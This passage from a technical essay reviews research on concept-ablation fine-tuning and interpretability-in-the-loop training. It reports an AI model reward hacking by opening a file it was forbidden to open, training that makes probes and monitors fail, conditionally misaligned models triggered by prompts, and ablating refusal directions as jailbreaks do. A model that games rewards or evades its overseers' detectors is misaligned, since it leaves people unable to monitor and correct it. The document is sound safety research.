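Repeated refits also had a drawback here. Under LEACE, the background direction turned toward the bird direction during training. Their cosine similarity rose from 0.04 to 0.39 in DINOv2 and from 0.14 to 0.44 in ResNet-50, so each new edit removed a direction that overlapped more with the bird direction. Under the Gradient × Input penalty, by contrast, this overlap had disappeared by the end of training in DINOv2.

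That penalty also comes closer to real erasure. Because it depends on the size of the activation along the background direction, it pushes the encoder to shrink that activation, which a projection does not do. When the researchers reduced the gradient through this part of the penalty, the background stayed readable along its original direction. Above a critical strength, it abruptly stopped being readable there. Even under the penalty, the scores of refitted probes fell only from 0.98 to 0.84 in the runs that tracked them over time, so much of the background remained.

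### Frequent refits in a language model

Refitting at every step led to a nonlinear code in the toy network, but one language-model experiment by Fel and colleagues suggests that this doesn't always happen. Using a method from Libon and colleagues, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct without its refusal training to give fewer harmful answers. The loss penalised harmfulness detected by a probe at layer 19, which they refitted after every update.

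After 400 updates, a new linear probe still detected harmful answers with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87 across Mistral's layers. A nonlinear probe improved on this by only 0.02 to 0.04, about the same as in a model trained without the penalty. If training had moved harmfulness into a product code, the nonlinear probe's advantage should have been larger.

Unlike the toy network, this experiment used a penalty, which leaves the activations in place, so the later layers could go on using a linear encoding. A projection that follows the concept would prevent that. Training also gave the models less pressure to preserve the unwanted concept, since it aimed to make their answers less harmful. The result therefore shows that frequent refitting is not enough to produce a nonlinear code, but it gives little evidence about a language model under repeated projection whose task still rewards the concept.

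### Ten rounds of ablating refusal

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) use relocation to make a behaviour harder to remove. In many chat models, ablating a single direction is enough to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, also work partly by reducing the activation along this direction. Coalson and Hong therefore train models to refuse in several independent ways.

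They run ten rounds of three steps each. First, they search for a direction that causes refusal in the current model, using an optimisation method that tests the effect of adding or ablating each candidate. Next, they add this direction to those from earlier rounds and project out the entire set at every layer and token. Finally, they train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts with the projection on. A second loss term, computed with the projection off, keeps the model's answers to 4,700 harmless prompts close to those of the original model.

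The finished Llama3-8B model was tested on 200 harmful prompts while more and more of the ten directions were ablated. With all ten ablated, it still gave harmful answers to only 1 percent of the prompts. A second model was trained in the same way, except that each round ablated only the latest direction. With all ten of that model's directions ablated, 97 percent of its answers were harmful.

When each round ablates only the latest direction, the model can go back to using the earlier ones during training. Refusals in the model trained this way still depended almost entirely on the ten directions the researchers had found. If the earlier directions stay ablated, the model has to learn a representation outside all of them.

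The contrast between 1 and 97 percent makes this result look more surprising than it is. The last round of the full method trains the model to refuse with all ten directions ablated, so the test repeats a training condition with new prompts. The comparison model was never trained to refuse with all ten ablated. Still, the full method shows that a language model can rebuild a behaviour after losing ten directions at every layer, so a lack of spare capacity is unlikely to stop a concept from moving to other directions. LoRA made the model about as robust as full fine-tuning did, but the rank-128 adapters were large for LoRA, with about 5 percent as many parameters as the model.

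### Where refusal went after the fifth round

The first five directions behave as linear re-encoding would predict. Their average cosine similarity with the model's activations was 0.07 to 0.08 on harmful prompts and at most 0.03 on harmless ones. Each direction was also added to the activations on harmless prompts to test whether it could cause refusal by itself. With five of the ten directions, the model answered fewer than 80 percent of the prompts, and with three of those five, it answered fewer than 10 percent.

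Directions six to ten barely activated on any of the prompts. Since the model still refused with all ten ablated, Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds encouraged mechanisms, such as nonlinear ones, that their search for directions can't capture. This would resemble the toy network, where repeated ablation eventually favoured a product code. However, each round here used about 10,000 training examples, which should leave plenty of time to rebuild a linear encoding. The toy network kept producing linear encodings when the intervals between ablations were longest.

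Another explanation is that the search stopped finding the directions that mattered. Each candidate had length 1 and had to be linearly independent of the earlier directions, but it passed if the part of it outside their span was longer than 0.00001. A candidate could therefore pass while being almost entirely a mixture of earlier directions. The activation measurements use only the new part of each direction, so a near-zero value could mean that the new part was little more than noise. The rule also guarantees that ten rounds will produce ten independent directions, so finding ten is not evidence that the model had ten separate ways to refuse.

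A third possibility is that the model may have learned to refuse whenever the ablated components were missing, even without recognising that the request was harmful. The training setup allows this because the projection was on for every harmful prompt and off for every harmless one. The model would then refuse under the ablation without having rebuilt a representation of harm. Giving it harmless prompts with all ten directions ablated would test this. This possibility can't fully explain the method's success, because the models also resisted jailbreaks better with the projection off. Averaged over five models and six types of attack, 1.6 percent of jailbreak attempts succeeded.

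A linear probe trained to recognise harmful prompts from activation components outside the span of the ten directions would distinguish between the first two explanations. If it succeeded, that would mean the search had missed a linear encoding. If it failed but a nonlinear probe succeeded, a nonlinear code would be more plausible, unless the nonlinear probe had done equally well before the ten rounds began.

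### How far the comparison with CAFT goes

In the refusal experiment, the target for every harmful training prompt is a refusal, so ablating the model's current way of refusing leaves a large error that a new way of refusing would correct. In the linear model's terms, E(δx_u) stays large until the model refuses again. CAFT, by contrast, relies on the model being able to learn its task without the ablated concept.

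This difference could explain why refusal came back round after round, while broad misalignment stayed near zero in Nadaf's projected model through two epochs. If the persona is only a shortcut for the narrow task, there may be nothing left for a second ablation to remove. But if training on the data keeps reinforcing the persona, removing even ten directions may not be enough, as the refusal experiment shows. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's results lie between these cases, since misalignment returned under their penalty, but penalising a second set of latents kept it lower.

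The ablations also differ in how much of the model they cover. Coalson and Hong project at every layer and token, which prevents a concept from returning along the old directions anywhere in the network. CAFT ablates at only three hooks, so a concept could still return along those directions elsewhere. Refusal came back even under the stricter ablation, and would presumably have come back more easily if fewer layers had been ablated.

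Their experiments also give a reason to choose the ablated directions carefully. On Gemma2-2B, they replaced the optimised directions with differences of means. The model resisted jailbreaks about as well as before, but its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 5.1 percentage points. They suggest that the differences of means overlapped with harmless concepts, which repeated ablation then damaged. In the small example at the start, the difference of means was the better choice because it removed all the linear information in one step. When developers accumulate directions over many rounds, however, they also remove more of any other concepts those directions contain.

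## How to test whether a concept has moved

A concept appears to have moved if a CAFT model gives no misaligned answers, the ablated direction no longer separates misaligned text from aligned text, and a newly fitted probe separates them perfectly. However, each of these results also fits other outcomes. To tell the outcomes apart, researchers need to take the same measurements on an untouched copy of the model and run experiments that change the activations instead of only reading them.

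### Why single measurements mislead

A model may rarely misbehave in a test because it never learned the concept, because it learned almost nothing, or because it misbehaves only on prompts outside the test. The concept could also have moved to other directions, if the later layers never learned to use the new encoding.

A low AUROC along the ablated direction v can be an artifact of the projection. While the projection is on, every activation has a component of exactly zero along v, so every example gets the same score and the AUROC is 0.5 regardless of what the model has learned.

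Even with the projection off, a low probe score doesn't necessarily show that the concept has left the original direction. In the harmfulness experiment by Fel and colleagues, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.30 on Mistral after 400 updates, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Reversing its sign would give 0.70, so the original direction still carried some information about harm. In a different run on the same model, the difference of means turned by about 50 degrees, but the original probe scored 0.84, compared with 0.87 without any harm penalty. A vector turned by 50 degrees keeps 64 percent of its length along its original direction, so a turn of this size is weak evidence that the concept has left that direction.

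A successful new probe is also ambiguous without a baseline, because it might have succeeded before any further training. In the toy residual network, a nonlinear probe predicted the unwanted feature with an R² of 0.98 after the first erasure, before training resumed. Linear probes can also succeed from the start if the concept already occupied several directions.

Probes can also succeed by overfitting. With 5,120 numbers per activation, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of 5,000 examples, even a random one, so only its score on held-out examples is informative.

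### Five levels of monitoring

Fel and colleagues rank detectors by how much each may differ from the original detector, from level 1, which changes nothing, to level 5, which replaces even the model.

| Level | Detector | What a success can reveal | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original direction, same layer | The old encoding is still there | Whether a new one exists as well |
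| 2 | New linear probe, same layer | Linear re-encoding, or directions the ablation missed | Which of the two, without a reading from before training |
| 3 | New nonlinear probe, same layer | A nonlinear code | Whether training created it and whether later layers can decode it |
| 4 | New probe at another layer | The concept is available elsewhere in the network | How it got there |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the text | Misbehaviour in the answers | How the tested model encodes the concept |

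Once developers remove the projection from a CAFT model, a new probe could succeed just by reading the old encoding along v. To test whether the concept has moved, they should therefore run the model without the projection, then apply P to the stored activations before fitting the probes for levels 2 and 3.

A nonlinear code would make level 2 fail and level 3 succeed. If levels 1 to 3 all fail, and the same kinds of probe succeeded on the untouched model, erasure at that layer is plausible. Level 4 then shows whether a later layer has the concept anyway.

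The probes at level 4 need refitting too. In the harmfulness runs, the penalty acted at layer 19, but the original probes became less accurate from about layer 6 upward because the gradient had passed through the layers below 19. Switching to an old probe at a neighbouring layer would therefore have failed in the same way. For CAFT, it also makes sense to probe the layers between the hooks, since the model can write along v there even during training.

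The judge models that produce the usual misalignment rates work at level 5. They can recognise a malicious answer without access to the activations. But as Fel and colleagues point out, an outside judge cannot determine whether a model's score depends on a concept, such as gender in the résumé example.

### Encoding and use

Even a carefully controlled probe shows only that a layer encodes the concept. Later layers may be unable to use it. A short calculation shows why this is so for a linear reader of the simplified product code, p = x_u × x_c. Just after an exact ablation, the error for a given input averages −β_u x_u. A linear reader could reduce that error through p only if p varied with it, but

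E(−β_u x_u p) = −β_u E(x_u² x_c) = −β_u E(x_c) = 0

Fel and colleagues prove the same for every fixed linear reader of the code in their network.

Testing use means changing the concept and watching the output. For Waterbirds, this can be as simple as swapping the background behind the same bird. For an internal test, let s(z) be a score that the later layers compute from an activation z, such as the log-probability of a misaligned answer. For a unit direction w, the measure is

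s(z) − s(z − (w·z)w)

which is the change in the score when the component along w is deleted. Fel and colleagues also use a version that replaces this component with the one from another example, which they call "shuffle".

The shuffled version avoids a common problem with deletion. Suppose the component along w averages 5 when the concept is present and 3 when it is absent. Deletion sets it to 0 in both cases, and the output could change simply because the later layers may never have received that value before. Shuffling keeps the component within its normal range. This matters for the persona directions because the untouched Qwen model's activations lie on the careful side of zero.

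If the later layers are linear and the component along w varies between examples, either measure is zero for every example if and only if that component has no effect on the layers' output. Real later layers are nonlinear, so the average effect could be small even when the effect on particular prompts is larger.

### Ablating and adding the new direction

If a new linear probe succeeds, the next step is to extract the concept direction again from the fine-tuned model. A difference of means is better for this than the probe's weights, which may point along whatever separates the examples most cleanly rather than the direction along which the concept changes the activation. On Waterbirds with a frozen encoder, Fel and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of about 90 percent when they penalised the difference of means, and about 80 percent when they penalised the direction of a logistic probe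 fitted on the same images.

The next step is to split the new direction d into its part inside the ablated subspace, AAᵀd, and its part outside, Pd. In the two-dimensional example from earlier, v is (0.6, 0.8), and a full rebuild under the projection changes the encoding to (1, 0.5). The inside part is v, with length 1, and the outside part is (0.4, −0.3), with length 0.5.

80 percent of the squared length still lies along the old direction, even though the new route has restored all of the lost reliance. A large overlap with the ablated subspace therefore doesn't rule out relocation. The part outside that subspace has to be tested separately, and its length compared with that of the same part in the untouched model.

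One test is to ablate the outside part while the fine-tuned model generates answers. If this reduces misbehaviour clearly more than ablating random directions of similar activity does, the model uses something outside the subspace that CAFT removed. Ablating one direction may not be enough. In the chest X-ray experiments, subspaces of eight directions constrained the classifier better than single directions did, so developers should also try ablating several leading directions together.

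If no linear ablation helps, researchers can replace the layer's entire activation with the one from the untouched model, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did. If this stops the misbehaviour, the layer carries the signal in a form that the linear tests missed, which could be a nonlinear code or more directions than the tests covered.

If a CAFT model already behaves well, ablation has no misbehaviour to remove. Adding the outside part to its activations can still be informative if the same is done to the model before fine-tuning. If only the CAFT model starts to misbehave, fine-tuning has made its later layers respond to that direction. If both models misbehave when similar amounts are added, the direction could already produce the behaviour before fine-tuning.

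The doses need to be small enough for the answers to stay coherent. In Nadaf's injection experiment, raising the dose from 30 to 50 percent of the typical activation length cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45.4 to 5.4 percent. But at the higher dose, fewer than 5 percent of answers were coherent and 87 percent of those were misaligned, so the model had not become safer.

### Nadaf's reconstitution test

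Nadaf combined extraction and addition to test whether editing a model's weights removes a disposition or only suppresses it. If the edit removed the disposition, bringing the behaviour back should take a larger push.

Nadaf edited the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had not been fine-tuned on bad advice. The edit changed six weight matrices at layers 18, 24 and 30 so that they could no longer write along 12 persona directions. Nadaf then added the leading persona direction at each of those layers in both the edited and the unedited model, at four doses up to 30 percent of the typical activation length.

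The outcome was a margin, the log-probability of a fixed misaligned answer minus that of a fixed aligned one, averaged over 75 prompts. The behaviour counted as returning at the lowest dose that raised a model's margin by more than 4 nats above its own starting value. (Four nats multiply the odds of the misaligned answer by about 55.)

Both models reached that threshold at the 15 percent dose. The margin rose about 21 percent faster with dose in the edited model than in the unedited one, while a random direction had almost no effect. Nadaf then extracted the persona subspace again from the edited model. About 97 percent of it lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to have cleared, compared with less than 0.1 percent expected by chance, so the persona had not moved.

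This usefully demonstrates how to tell whether a concept was removed or moved, but it is not evidence about what training does. Nadaf did not train the model after the edit, so the persona could not have moved. The other layers still wrote into the same directions, and the persona probably never left the activations.

The unchanged dose is also not very surprising. Adding the direction to the residual stream bypasses the edited matrices, and the edit did not change the weights that later layers use to read the stream, so the edit probably could not have raised the required dose by much.

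The doses were 7.5 percentage points apart, so the test could have missed a smaller shift. Neither model generated answers in this test, and a higher margin does not mean the model would choose the misaligned answer. In the earlier injection experiment, the untouched model gave misaligned answers only 0.3 percent of the time at the 15 percent dose.

The same test would be more informative on a CAFT model, because training could have changed both where the concept is and how later layers respond to it. The response to the part outside the original persona directions matters more than the response along them. CAFT is not meant to stop the model from responding to those directions, so it would not count against the method if the behaviour returned at the usual dose along them.

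### Trigger prompts

Nadaf also gave the edited model a prompt that presents bad behaviour as expected, without adding any persona direction. The margin rose, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. It is above the 4-nat threshold in the main text but below it in the appendix and its table of results.

This is a single condition with no series of doses, and the listed comparisons do not include the unedited model with the same prompt, even though a prompt like this might raise the margin in any model. Nadaf describes the disposition as "relocated behind a context", but this is a relocation in when the behaviour appears, and the concept could stay in the same directions throughout.

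There is much better evidence that a mitigation can hide misbehaviour behind a trigger. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied three common treatments for emergent misalignment:

- mixing benign examples into the bad training data
- fine-tuning afterwards on helpful, honest and harmless answers
- inoculation prompting

All three treatments could appear to work on standard tests, but with the right trigger in the prompt, the treated models were as broadly misaligned as untreated ones. Dubiński and colleagues warn that such triggers can be hard to predict or list in advance.

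They did not test CAFT, so it is unknown whether it has the same weakness. It would be unwise to assume it doesn't, since the three treatments with this weakness also looked successful on standard tests.

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* describes a related problem across seven inoculation setups. Models often learn to show a trait only when some pattern from the training data is present, so keeping or removing that pattern during evaluation can change the result. CAFT creates an unusual pattern of this kind by removing the component along v during training. The behavioural tests should therefore also run with the projection on, even though nobody plans to deploy the model that way.

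### A protocol for a CAFT run

A good test needs at least four models: the original model, a plain fine-tune, the CAFT model, and a model fine-tuned with a random subspace projected out. The random subspace should have the same number of dimensions as the concept subspace. Nadaf's main experiment did not settle whether removing any heavily used subspace would have the same effect, so a fifth model should be fine-tuned with an unrelated subspace projected out that carries a similar share of the activations' squared length. All the fine-tuned models should be trained on the same examples in the same order, with at least three random seeds each.

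A successful CAFT model may produce no misaligned answers to probe, so developers need a fixed set of misaligned and aligned texts for every model to read. The set should exclude any text used to choose the ablated directions. Nadaf took misaligned and aligned answers of matched length from the same three misaligned models, which makes the probes less likely to detect writing style rather than alignment. Fitting the probes on some topics and testing them on others guards against probes that only detect a subject or a template.

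Before training, the developers should fit linear and nonlinear probes outside the subspace they plan to ablate, at every layer with a hook and at several layers after it. They should also add the leading directions outside the subspace to the model's activations and record whether the model misbehaves. Without these measurements, they cannot tell a new encoding of the concept from one that the ablation missed.

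*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* tests whether safeguards prevent broad misalignment, still allow the narrow misbehaviour, let the model learn benign tasks, and keep its answers coherent. A behavioural test of CAFT needs to measure all four, along with the training loss, and to include prompts that might trigger misalignment. These could be unrelated questions in the format of the training data, or prompts that invite bad behaviour. The untouched model should get the same prompts.

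Testing whether the model can still portray a bad character would help to show what abilities it lost to the projection. Nadaf ran such a test on a different intervention, which stopped fine-tuning from writing along eight directions that three misaligned models had used. The margin for portraying a bad character fell from 9.31 to 3.50 nats, but was 9.56 when eight random directions were blocked instead.

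Each behavioural test and each probe should run both with the projection on and with it off. It is also worth checking that the hooks ran during training. Nadaf rejected any run in which they had not, because the result would look like an ordinary fine-tune.

The toy network had rebuilt a linear encoding by step 100, so first measuring a quarter of the way through training could miss the rebuilding. It would be sensible to save several checkpoints in the first 100 steps, then space them more widely and train for at least one more epoch. If the outside part grows while the training loss is still high and levels off as the loss falls, that would fit the linear theory well.

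**Repeated rounds.** If the CAFT model has usable directions for the concept outside the ablated subspace, the developers can add them to the subspace and retrain from the untouched model. If the concept occupied several directions from the start, enough rounds should ablate them all, as long as the ablation doesn't also destroy the model's ability to do the task. If training builds new directions, each run should produce some that the untouched model did not use for the concept.

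Starting again keeps the comparison clean, but it does not show what happens when developers refit the ablation during a single run. Testing that requires a separate experiment that varies the interval between refits and uses nonlinear probes at every checkpoint, because frequent refits led to a nonlinear code in the toy network.

Answers to the same prompt are not independent, so the analysis should treat each prompt as the unit. One of Nadaf's test sets has 195 rows but only 75 distinct prompts. For one of the weight edits, the result seemed to rule out a large effect when Nadaf counted rows, but not when the unit was the prompt.

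The table shows how to read the combined results. "Outside" means outside the originally ablated subspace, and the projection is off unless noted otherwise.

| Pattern in the CAFT model | Most likely outcome | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the narrow task, behaves well even with triggers, and outside probes match the untouched model | The concept was never learned | Include triggers based on the training data |
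| Behaves well but also fails to learn the narrow task | Training had little effect, or the task depends on the concept | Compare the training loss with the plain fine-tune |
| Outside linear probe improves; ablating its direction reduces misbehaviour; adding it affects this model much more than the untouched one | Linear re-encoding | Random-subspace model does not show the same change |
| Outside linear probe stays weak; nonlinear probe improves; linear ablation leaves the misbehaviour in place | Nonlinear code | A later layer can decode it |
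| Outside linear probe was already good; adding its direction affects both models about equally | Several directions from the start | A larger subspace leaves nothing for linear probes to read in the untouched model |
| All probes fail at the layer, inside and outside the subspace | Erasure at that layer | The same probes succeed on the untouched model; probes at later layers fail too |
| Misbehaves with the projection on but not off | The behaviour depends on the missing component | The untouched model behaves well with the projection on |
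| Misbehaves only with a trigger | Conditional misbehaviour, with or without relocation | Repeat the probes and ablations on trigger prompts |

More than one row can apply. Suppose the outside linear probe has an AUROC of 0.80 in the untouched model, 0.86 after fine-tuning with a random subspace removed, and 0.95 after CAFT. Part of the concept was already outside the ablated subspace before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning of any kind might explain the rise to 0.86, and ablating this concept might explain the further 0.09. The developers would still need to show that the model can use what the probe found before calling that increase relocation.

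## Whether the ablated directions can still be used as detectors

The direction v ablated in a CAFT run might also serve as a detector. Developers chose v because activations along it vary with the unwanted concept, so they could keep measuring the deployed model's activations along v and raise an alarm when the value is high. This works only if fine-tuning left the concept's original encoding intact and did not create a new one that produces the behaviour instead.

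### Three detectors and the labels they need

Developers can compute a score from the ablated direction without new labels, but they need labelled examples to check that the score still tracks the concept and to choose an alarm threshold. In the principal-component version of CAFT, they may have no such examples, because they only judged which passages activated each component.

Refitting a probe after training requires running examples with and without the concept through the new model, but the old labels can be reused. Fel and colleagues estimated their sycophancy direction from 4,706 conversations. The original model gave in to the user in 2,217 of them. To estimate the direction again during training, they ran the same conversations through the current model and kept the original labels, so each refit needed computation but no new labelling. They also built three separate sets of 96 matched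 pairs for fitting, calibrating and testing their probes.

An independent detector has had no influence on training. It could be a probe for the same concept fitted on other data, or a judge model that reads the answers. It needs its own labels, and developers also can't use it to guide training decisions. If they repeatedly choose the checkpoint or learning rate that gives the best score on the detector, they are manually training against it.

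The harmfulness experiments of Fel and colleagues show why it helps to test a model on prompts that were not used to select it. They accepted only checkpoints that answered at least 80 percent of a set of harmless prompts. The selected Mistral model answered 80 percent of that set but only 67 percent of the harmless prompts they had not used for selection. Some of the gap comes from the prompts themselves, since the original model answered 98 percent of the first set and 91 percent of the second.

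If the ablation worked, the CAFT model gives few misaligned answers. Collecting 100 misaligned answers would take about 360 answers from Nadaf's ordinary fine-tune, at a rate of 27.7 percent, and about 6,250 from Drake and Eberstadt's projected model, at 1.6 percent. Nadaf's projected model produced none in 2,100. With so few, it is hard even to test a detector. For example, with 10 misaligned and 1,000 aligned answers, a detector whose true AUROC is 0.9 could easily score anywhere from 0.77 to nearly 1.

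The rarity of misaligned answers is also a problem when a detector is put to use. If one answer in 1,000 is misaligned, and a detector catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest, about 98 percent of its alarms would be false.

The protocol above has the CAFT model read misaligned text from other models, which tests whether its activations distinguish bad text from good. It does not test whether those activations would reveal the CAFT model's own misbehaviour, and a detector can pass one test and fail the other.

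### What the linear result implies for the ablated direction

In the two-layer linear model, the part of the encoder that writes along v gets no gradient while the projection is on, so the reading along v is the same function of the input before and after training. In the two-dimensional example, the fully rebuilt column (1, 0.5) gives a reading of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1 per unit of the feature, as it did originally. Once developers remove the projection, a detector along v should give every input the same score as before training.

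This is an inference from the theory. Fel and colleagues prove that the old encoding is frozen, but in their toy models they monitor the activation after the projection has removed its component along v.

Even if the inference holds, it shows only that v is a good detector of the feature in the input, such as an image background. The reading is 1 whether all or none of the model's reliance on the feature goes through the new route.

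A persona is harder to detect because the input may contain no sign of it. Suppose the original model's activation along v is −1 when it answers carefully and +1 when it speaks as a reckless character, and that later layers give reckless advice when the activations along v and a second direction add up to more than zero. If fine-tuning teaches the model to produce an activation of 2 along the second direction in every answer, the sum becomes −1 + 2 = 1 and the advice is reckless, while the detector along v still reads −1. The detector could still read +1 on a reckless passage written by another model, so it could pass a test on such passages and still miss the fine-tuned model's recklessness.

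The old interpretation of these directions is also less reliable in a residual network, because only the last block before the projection has a partly frozen output map, and the inputs to that map can change.

Weight decay also causes drift, because it shrinks every trained weight slightly at each step and no gradient along v counteracts it. With the toy residual network's settings (a learning rate of 0.05 and a decay of 0.001), 6,000 steps would shrink the "frozen" part of that map by about a quarter. If every score shrank equally, the AUROC would stay the same, but the old alarm threshold would be too high. LoRA mostly avoids this because it doesn't train the original weights.

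### Reading before and after an eraser

Fel and colleagues came closest to testing this in the Waterbirds runs where they refitted LEACE at every step. In the activations just before this eraser, the original background direction kept an AUROC above 0.94 in both DINOv2 and ResNet-50.

The same kind of detector scored near chance when applied after an eraser, even in runs with a frozen encoder, whose representation of the background could not have changed. Erasure lowers the score by itself, so anyone who wants to use v as a monitor for a CAFT model should evaluate it with the projection off.

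Surprisingly, updating the direction made detection worse in both models. The current difference of means had an AUROC of 0.92 in ResNet-50 and 0.87 in DINOv2. It had turned toward the bird direction, so its score probably also varied with the bird, which is noise for a background detector. A newly fitted linear probe stayed above 0.96. The difference of means was better for finding a direction to penalise, but fitting a classifier makes more sense for monitoring.

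These results are encouraging for CAFT, with two reservations. First, refitting LEACE at every step also erased any new linear encoding before the classifier could use it, whereas CAFT's fixed projection would leave such an encoding usable. Second, a background is visible in the input, and the linear result is most reassuring for concepts of that kind.

### Training on a detector's score

The language-model evidence comes from experiments in which Fel and colleagues trained on a probe's score without ablating anything. These experiments help show how a detector fails.

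Suppose training penalises the average score s that a probe gives to the model's answers, and let π be the probability that the model assigns to an answer. The gradient of the average score has two parts:

∇E(s) = E(s ∇log π) + E(∇s)

The ∇log π term makes high-scoring answers less likely. The ∇s term changes the model's activations so that the same answer gets a lower score. Developers can remove the ∇s term by treating the score as a fixed number, like an ordinary reward in reinforcement learning. If they leave it in, training directly favours activations that the probe misclassifies.

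Fel and colleagues studied reward hacking by training Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, on an arithmetic game called Countdown. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but the prompt gives only a range that contains the target. The exact value is in a file that the prompt forbids the model to open. The target is always the lowest number in the range, so the model can earn the full reward without opening the file. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15 percent to 100 percent within ten updates.

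The researchers then penalised a layer-19 score for cheating. Every version of the penalty nearly eliminated cheating, and the share of honest solutions rose to 96–98 percent. To test the original probe, they ran each checkpoint on transcripts that the base model had written. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the probe's accuracy on forbidden actions and its accuracy on permitted ones. Guessing would score 0.5.

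When the gradient flowed through the probe's score, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 by update 150. When the score was used only in the reward, the probe's accuracy stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A refitted linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 at every checkpoint, so the model still encoded the difference between the two kinds of action. The model's good behaviour did not reveal that the original detector had stopped working.

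Part of the fall in balanced accuracy may come from using a fixed threshold. If all the scores shift in one direction, balanced accuracy can collapse even if cheating still scores higher than honest play. A few labelled examples would be enough to reset the threshold. But the direction a probe uses to detect cheating had also moved. The refitted probe's average cosine similarity with the original was 0.53 when the gradient flowed through the score, compared with 0.65 to 0.75 in the other runs.

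The same pattern appeared in the harmfulness experiments with Mistral and Llama. After 50 updates with the gradient flowing through the probe, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, whether the probe used in training stayed fixed or was updated with the model. A new linear probe scored 0.84 to 0.86. When the researchers used the same probe's score only as a reward, the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86.

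To isolate the effect of the direct gradient, they also began with a loss that scored the model's answers using a frozen copy of the original model, so its gradient could act only through word probabilities. Adding a penalty on the trained model's own activations lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama. Each setting had only one seed, but the result agrees with the Countdown result, which used three seeds.

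CAFT has neither part of this gradient, since no detector score enters the loss and the gradient through the hook does not favour a lower reading along v. I therefore expect CAFT to degrade the ablated direction as a detector less than training through the probes' scores degraded these probes. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether the direction would detect misbehaviour produced by a new encoding, because the detector tests used existing texts.

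### Why a direction can turn while its detector keeps working

In the Mistral run mentioned earlier, the reward was a score from the frozen copy. The difference of means turned by about 50 degrees, but the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84. Training through the probe ruined the detector, even though it turned the difference of means by a similar amount, up to 62 degrees.

The angle between the old and new concept directions is a poor guide to whether a detector still works, because the detector depends only on activations along its own direction. Suppose the average activations with and without a concept differ by (1, 0), and the detector uses the first coordinate. If training adds 1.19 along the second coordinate, the new difference is (1, 1.19), which points 50 degrees away from the old one. The gap in the detector's average scores is still 1. If the spread of the scores is also unchanged,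 so is the detector's AUROC.

If the difference had instead turned by 50 degrees without getting longer, the gap would have shrunk to 0.64 of its original size. For normally distributed scores with the same spread, this would lower an AUROC of 0.87 to about 0.77. Even without any rotation, doubling the spread along the detector's direction would lower the same AUROC to about 0.71.

The linear theory predicts the harmless kind of turn under a fixed projection, because the old part of the encoding stays the same while a new part grows at right angles to it. Something similar happened in ResNet-50 under LEACE. Within 20 steps, the part of the background encoding outside the original direction had become larger than the part along it, so the encoding had turned by more than 45 degrees. The original direction still detected the background well.

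So developers should not decide whether to trust or discard v based only on whether it still matches a newly estimated concept direction.

### Reading the answers with a frozen copy

Developers can also keep a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, run it on the CAFT model's answers, and measure the copy's activations along v. The copy has not changed, so v should work as well there as it did when they found it. This method needs no new labels, but it requires a second forward pass for each answer, and the unusual style of a fine-tuned model's answers could still cause detection errors.

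Like any outside judge, the frozen copy can detect only what is visible in the text. But if answers that are clearly misaligned give a high reading along v in the copy and a low one in the CAFT model, something outside v may be producing them. Those answers would be a good place to start looking for a new encoding.

A frozen copy of the probe becomes less trustworthy if developers train on its score. Fel and colleagues used such a reward in longer runs, training Mistral for 400 updates and Llama for 1,000. The original probe still had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.86 on the trained models, and measured harmfulness was only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the models had learned to produce text that scored well without being useful. They responded to harmful prompts with long moral lectures or strings of refusals, and they answered only 40 and 58 percent of harmless prompts.

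### Whether to use interpretability tools in training at all

Some people think developers should keep interpretability tools out of training altogether. In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training an AI with them "the most forbidden technique". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had given the reason in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The forum post *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes both, then defends some training of this kind.

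The Countdown result is close to what they feared. Cheating disappeared, the original probe did little better than chance, and a developer relying on it would have had no warning. The objection applies less directly to CAFT, which has no penalty that a model could lower by evading a detector. But if training rebuilds the concept outside v, developers still lose a detector they might have needed for an audit.

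Others want researchers to study the risk before anyone rules the technique out. Fel and colleagues cite Neel Nanda, a co-author of the CAFT paper, in support of further research. The argument seems strong to me. Every kind of training pushes a model toward some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and which measures fail first is an empirical question. The answer should also depend on whether the model can learn its task without the unwanted concept. Researchers can test this on small models at little risk, so one can support the research and still oppose using the technique on the most capable models.

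Fel and colleagues go further, arguing that training through internal representations works and that developers can manage its effects on monitoring by moving up the five monitoring levels when the original detector fails. They work at Goodfire, which calls designing models this way its "long-term north star", so they have a stake in the answer. To their credit, they report in detail how their own detectors failed.

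Their evidence supports refitting but doesn't yet show that it will always work. Their detector results for language models come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they say it is an open question whether the mostly favourable results will hold for the largest models and training runs. They also warn that longer training can damage the original detector even when the scoring model is frozen, and leave the effect of training length to future work.

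In the longer harmfulness runs, the penalty also stopped applying to some tokens because their activations grew too long, which is different from the concept moving to a new direction, being encoded nonlinearly or being erased. The setup excluded any token whose activation was more than twice the typical length, and training through the probe lengthened activations until some passed this limit. A low penalty could therefore mean that activations had passed the limit. In the run with direct gradients, the researchers tracked the original probe only on tokens below the limit, so its scores leave out the excluded tokens.

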